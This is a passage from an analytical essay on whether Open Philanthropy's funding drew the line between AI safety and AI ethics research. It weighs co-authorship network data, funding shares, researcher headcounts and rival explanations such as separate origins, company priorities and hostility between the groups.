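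The study found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors on the same side. To check that this was not an accident of the network's shape, the researchers kept the network and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. In the shuffled versions, a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 21.5 per cent of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 16.9 per cent in the real network.

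The separation is real but smaller than the 83 per cent suggests. Roytburg and Miller also found that 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two sides, and Roytburg and Miller called the connection fragile. But the figure was still 53 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from a few authors being very prolific, which is common in science.

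Roytburg and Miller suggest that separate conferences, funding streams and university departments sustain the divide, but they did not measure whether any of these causes it. Their data begin five years after the first grants, so they cannot show whether the two groups were closer before the money arrived. Some separation is normal between people with different training, even without a funder's influence. Heart surgeons and epidemiologists, for example, seldom write papers together, though both want fewer people to die of heart disease.

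### One funder's share

Open Philanthropy could have shaped the field more easily if it funded most of the work, but whether it funded most of it depends on what counts as the field. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, counts research on risks from advanced AI and deliberately omits fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. He estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million.

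The table starts with those three funders and adds other kinds of spending one at a time. The company and academic figures are McAleese's. The last row is only an illustration, which assumes that the ten foundations that announced $200 million in November 2023 spent it evenly over five years.

| What counts as AI safety spending | Added | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three existential-risk funders | $80 million | $80 million | 57% |
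| Also companies' safety teams | $32 million | $112 million | 41% |
| Also related academic work, such as robustness | $64 million | $176 million | 26% |
| Also fairness and other present harms | $40 million | $216 million | 21% |

The same $46 million is more than half of the field's funding on the narrowest count and about a fifth on the broadest. If the foundations had spent all $200 million in one year, the share on the broadest count would have been 12 per cent.

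None of the added amounts is precise. McAleese guessed the size of each company's safety team, multiplied it by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. His range for the companies is $19 million to $54 million, which would put Open Philanthropy's share in the second row between 34 and 46 per cent. The $64 million for academia is his upper bound. His best guess, which excludes the National Science Foundation's safety programme, is $1 million, because he thinks existential-risk funders already pay for most of the academic groups that work on AI safety. With that guess, adding academia would leave the share at 41 per cent.

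The funder's share of philanthropic spending is higher in newer figures. The amounts for 2025 in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $554 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied $400 million of that, or 72 per cent. The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient will give $1 billion in 2026, but its share would fall to about 56 per cent. It also forecasts that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will move $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million. The bulletin's figures are rough and count some money twice. They also exclude companies' own research, although the line between philanthropy and company money is becoming harder to draw because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

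All such shares are somewhat circular. McAleese estimated the size of the field largely by adding up donations from funders who share Open Philanthropy's aims, so Open Philanthropy was bound to look large. Lists of research can have the same problem. In comments on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a collection of papers on the safety of transformative AI, one researcher asked why it included his work on verification but not very similar work from another group. Another commenter said the list was biased towards safety organisations. If compilers look first at the organisations that funders support, those organisations will seem to produce most of the research.

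### Counting people instead of dollars

Gavin Leech argued in 2020 that such counts missed most of the relevant research. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he tried to estimate how many academics were helping to solve the problem of controlling very advanced AI without necessarily meaning to. He started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then estimated the relevant fraction:

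relevant fraction = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes present systems safer. CS is the part of capability research that also helps with present safety. SL is the part of present safety research that would also help with far more advanced AI. Leech then discounted the result by 80 per cent, assuming that a researcher aiming at something else contributes only a fifth as much.

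Some invented numbers show how the formula works. With 90,000 researchers, C at 80 per cent, S at 10 per cent, CS at 5 per cent and SL at 10 per cent, the relevant fraction is 1.4 per cent, or 1,260 people, who count as 252 after the discount. Leech cites a review that named about 110 AI researchers publishing on the subject in 2019, most of them in or near effective altruism. On these numbers, outsiders contributed more than twice as much as that group. But if only 2 per cent of present safety research carries over to advanced AI, rather than 10, the 252 falls to 50, less than half the group's contribution.

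Nobody knows the true value of SL, and Leech warned readers not to trust his averages. In the comments, one critic guessed that effective altruists did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value, because the core problems needed people who were actually trying to solve them. Another said that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because universities employ many zoologists.

This disagreement affects whether the money drew the boundary or followed it. If Leech is right, much of the useful research would have existed without the funders, who mainly gave part of it a name. If his critics are right, the funders paid for a large part of the research that matters, and a field doing that research might barely exist without them.

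Headcounts vary just as widely. In his 2025 analysis, McAleese counted about 600 full-time technical AI safety workers worldwide and 500 in policy and other non-technical jobs. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers contained only safety keywords, though most had just one paper in the sample.

McAleese's list is also less strict than his definition of the field in the funding overview. It includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which are known for work on present harms, but not Data & Society or the Distributed AI Research Institute. It also counts 20 people at Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which Leech had cited as an example of academics doing relevant work without mentioning alignment. Whether a group counts as part of the field can therefore depend on who makes the list.

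### What the funder intended

Open Philanthropy meant to build a field. In its 2017 review, it described its grant to the Future of Life Institute as "primarily aimed at helping grow and develop the field of AI safety". Open Philanthropy hoped the competition the grant supported would lead researchers in neighbouring subjects to consider safety, make such work look more legitimate and open lines of research for others to follow. Luke Muehlhauser also studied the early growth of other fields for the organisation that year, so its interest in how fields form went beyond this grant.

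That intention makes it harder to describe the funding as a simple purchase of research, but it doesn't prove that the grants worked. The institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the competition and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but such totals include work that would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy thought its effect on the wider benefits was probably small, since the competition would have gone ahead without it.

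Wanting to build a field also doesn't imply wanting to keep others out. A university that founds a department of marine biology wants more marine biologists, but it may have no opinion on whether people who study lakes are biologists too.

The best evidence that field-building succeeded comes from training. MATS, which Open Philanthropy has helped to fund, was the main organisation behind 48 of the safety papers in the LessWrong count, more than any other. Mila, a Canadian research institute, had 46 and Google DeepMind 42. The counting method favoured MATS, because training programmes got credit even when they appeared only in the acknowledgements, while a company had to lead a paper to get credit. Still, Open Philanthropy, an existential-risk funder, clearly helped to train new researchers as well as paying existing ones.

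### Other explanations

AI safety and AI ethics research had separate origins well before 2015. McAleese dates the opening of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to 2000 and that of the Future of Humanity Institute to 2005. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to philosophers who wrote about superintelligence, and ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Fairness researchers were building their own conference out of smaller workshops at about the time of the first safety competition. Open Philanthropy did not create the gap between the fields, though it could have widened it or helped close it.

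Silva gives a less neutral account of those origins. Following Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, Silva argues that the safety movement inherited ideas about intelligence from eugenics, and that this explains whose suffering it overlooks. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none mentions Black communities. This is partly because Silva's definitions put most work on social bias in the ethics category, as Silva acknowledges. But Silva also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, in any category, and only three described racial harm in safety terms. That is good evidence of a division in vocabulary, but it cannot show that eugenics caused the division, because researchers trained in separate fields would also describe their work differently.

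AI companies had their own reasons for a narrow definition. Silva notes that their frameworks for judging when a model would be too dangerous mostly cover the same risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Nvidia's also covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use, so the others could have included discrimination too. Company staff also write safety papers. In the LessWrong count, Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of them, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51.

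The companies' role was not fully independent of philanthropy, since Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and taken advice from one of Anthropic's founders. But the timing suggests that new technology mattered more than new grants. In Silva's data, safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after chatbots came into wide use. Coefficient's technical safety grants more than tripled only in 2025. Earlier grants could have contributed, because research takes time to publish. Open Philanthropy made its alignment awards in 2022, and McAleese estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave $32 million to AI safety that year, though bankruptcy may have stopped some of it. But 120 papers across all eight years acknowledge Open Philanthropy, so they could directly account for only a small part of the one-year increase of 420.

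Hostility may also have kept the groups apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the atmosphere as divisive and sometimes unhealthy. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told an interviewer in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". A fairness researcher who heard that might not apply to his institute even if her project was eligible. Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from the other side that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. The distraction claim is partly about funding, so the grants may have caused some of the hostility.

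Many researchers may have cared about safety before anyone offered to pay them to work on it. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, 68 per cent said the field should give safety a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey from 2016. The later survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, and this change in wording may explain some of the increase. The respondents were not necessarily worried about extinction, but an existential-risk funder could recruit from a large group already sympathetic to safety in this broad sense.

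The effects of conviction and money are hard to separate because researchers usually need both to work on a problem. Leech observed in 2020 that several of the most influential people in AI supported work on alignment, but often only verbally. A professor who agrees that the problem matters still needs to pay a student to work on it. If the only grant she can get is for fairness, she may hire a student to work on that instead, even though she still worries about superintelligence.
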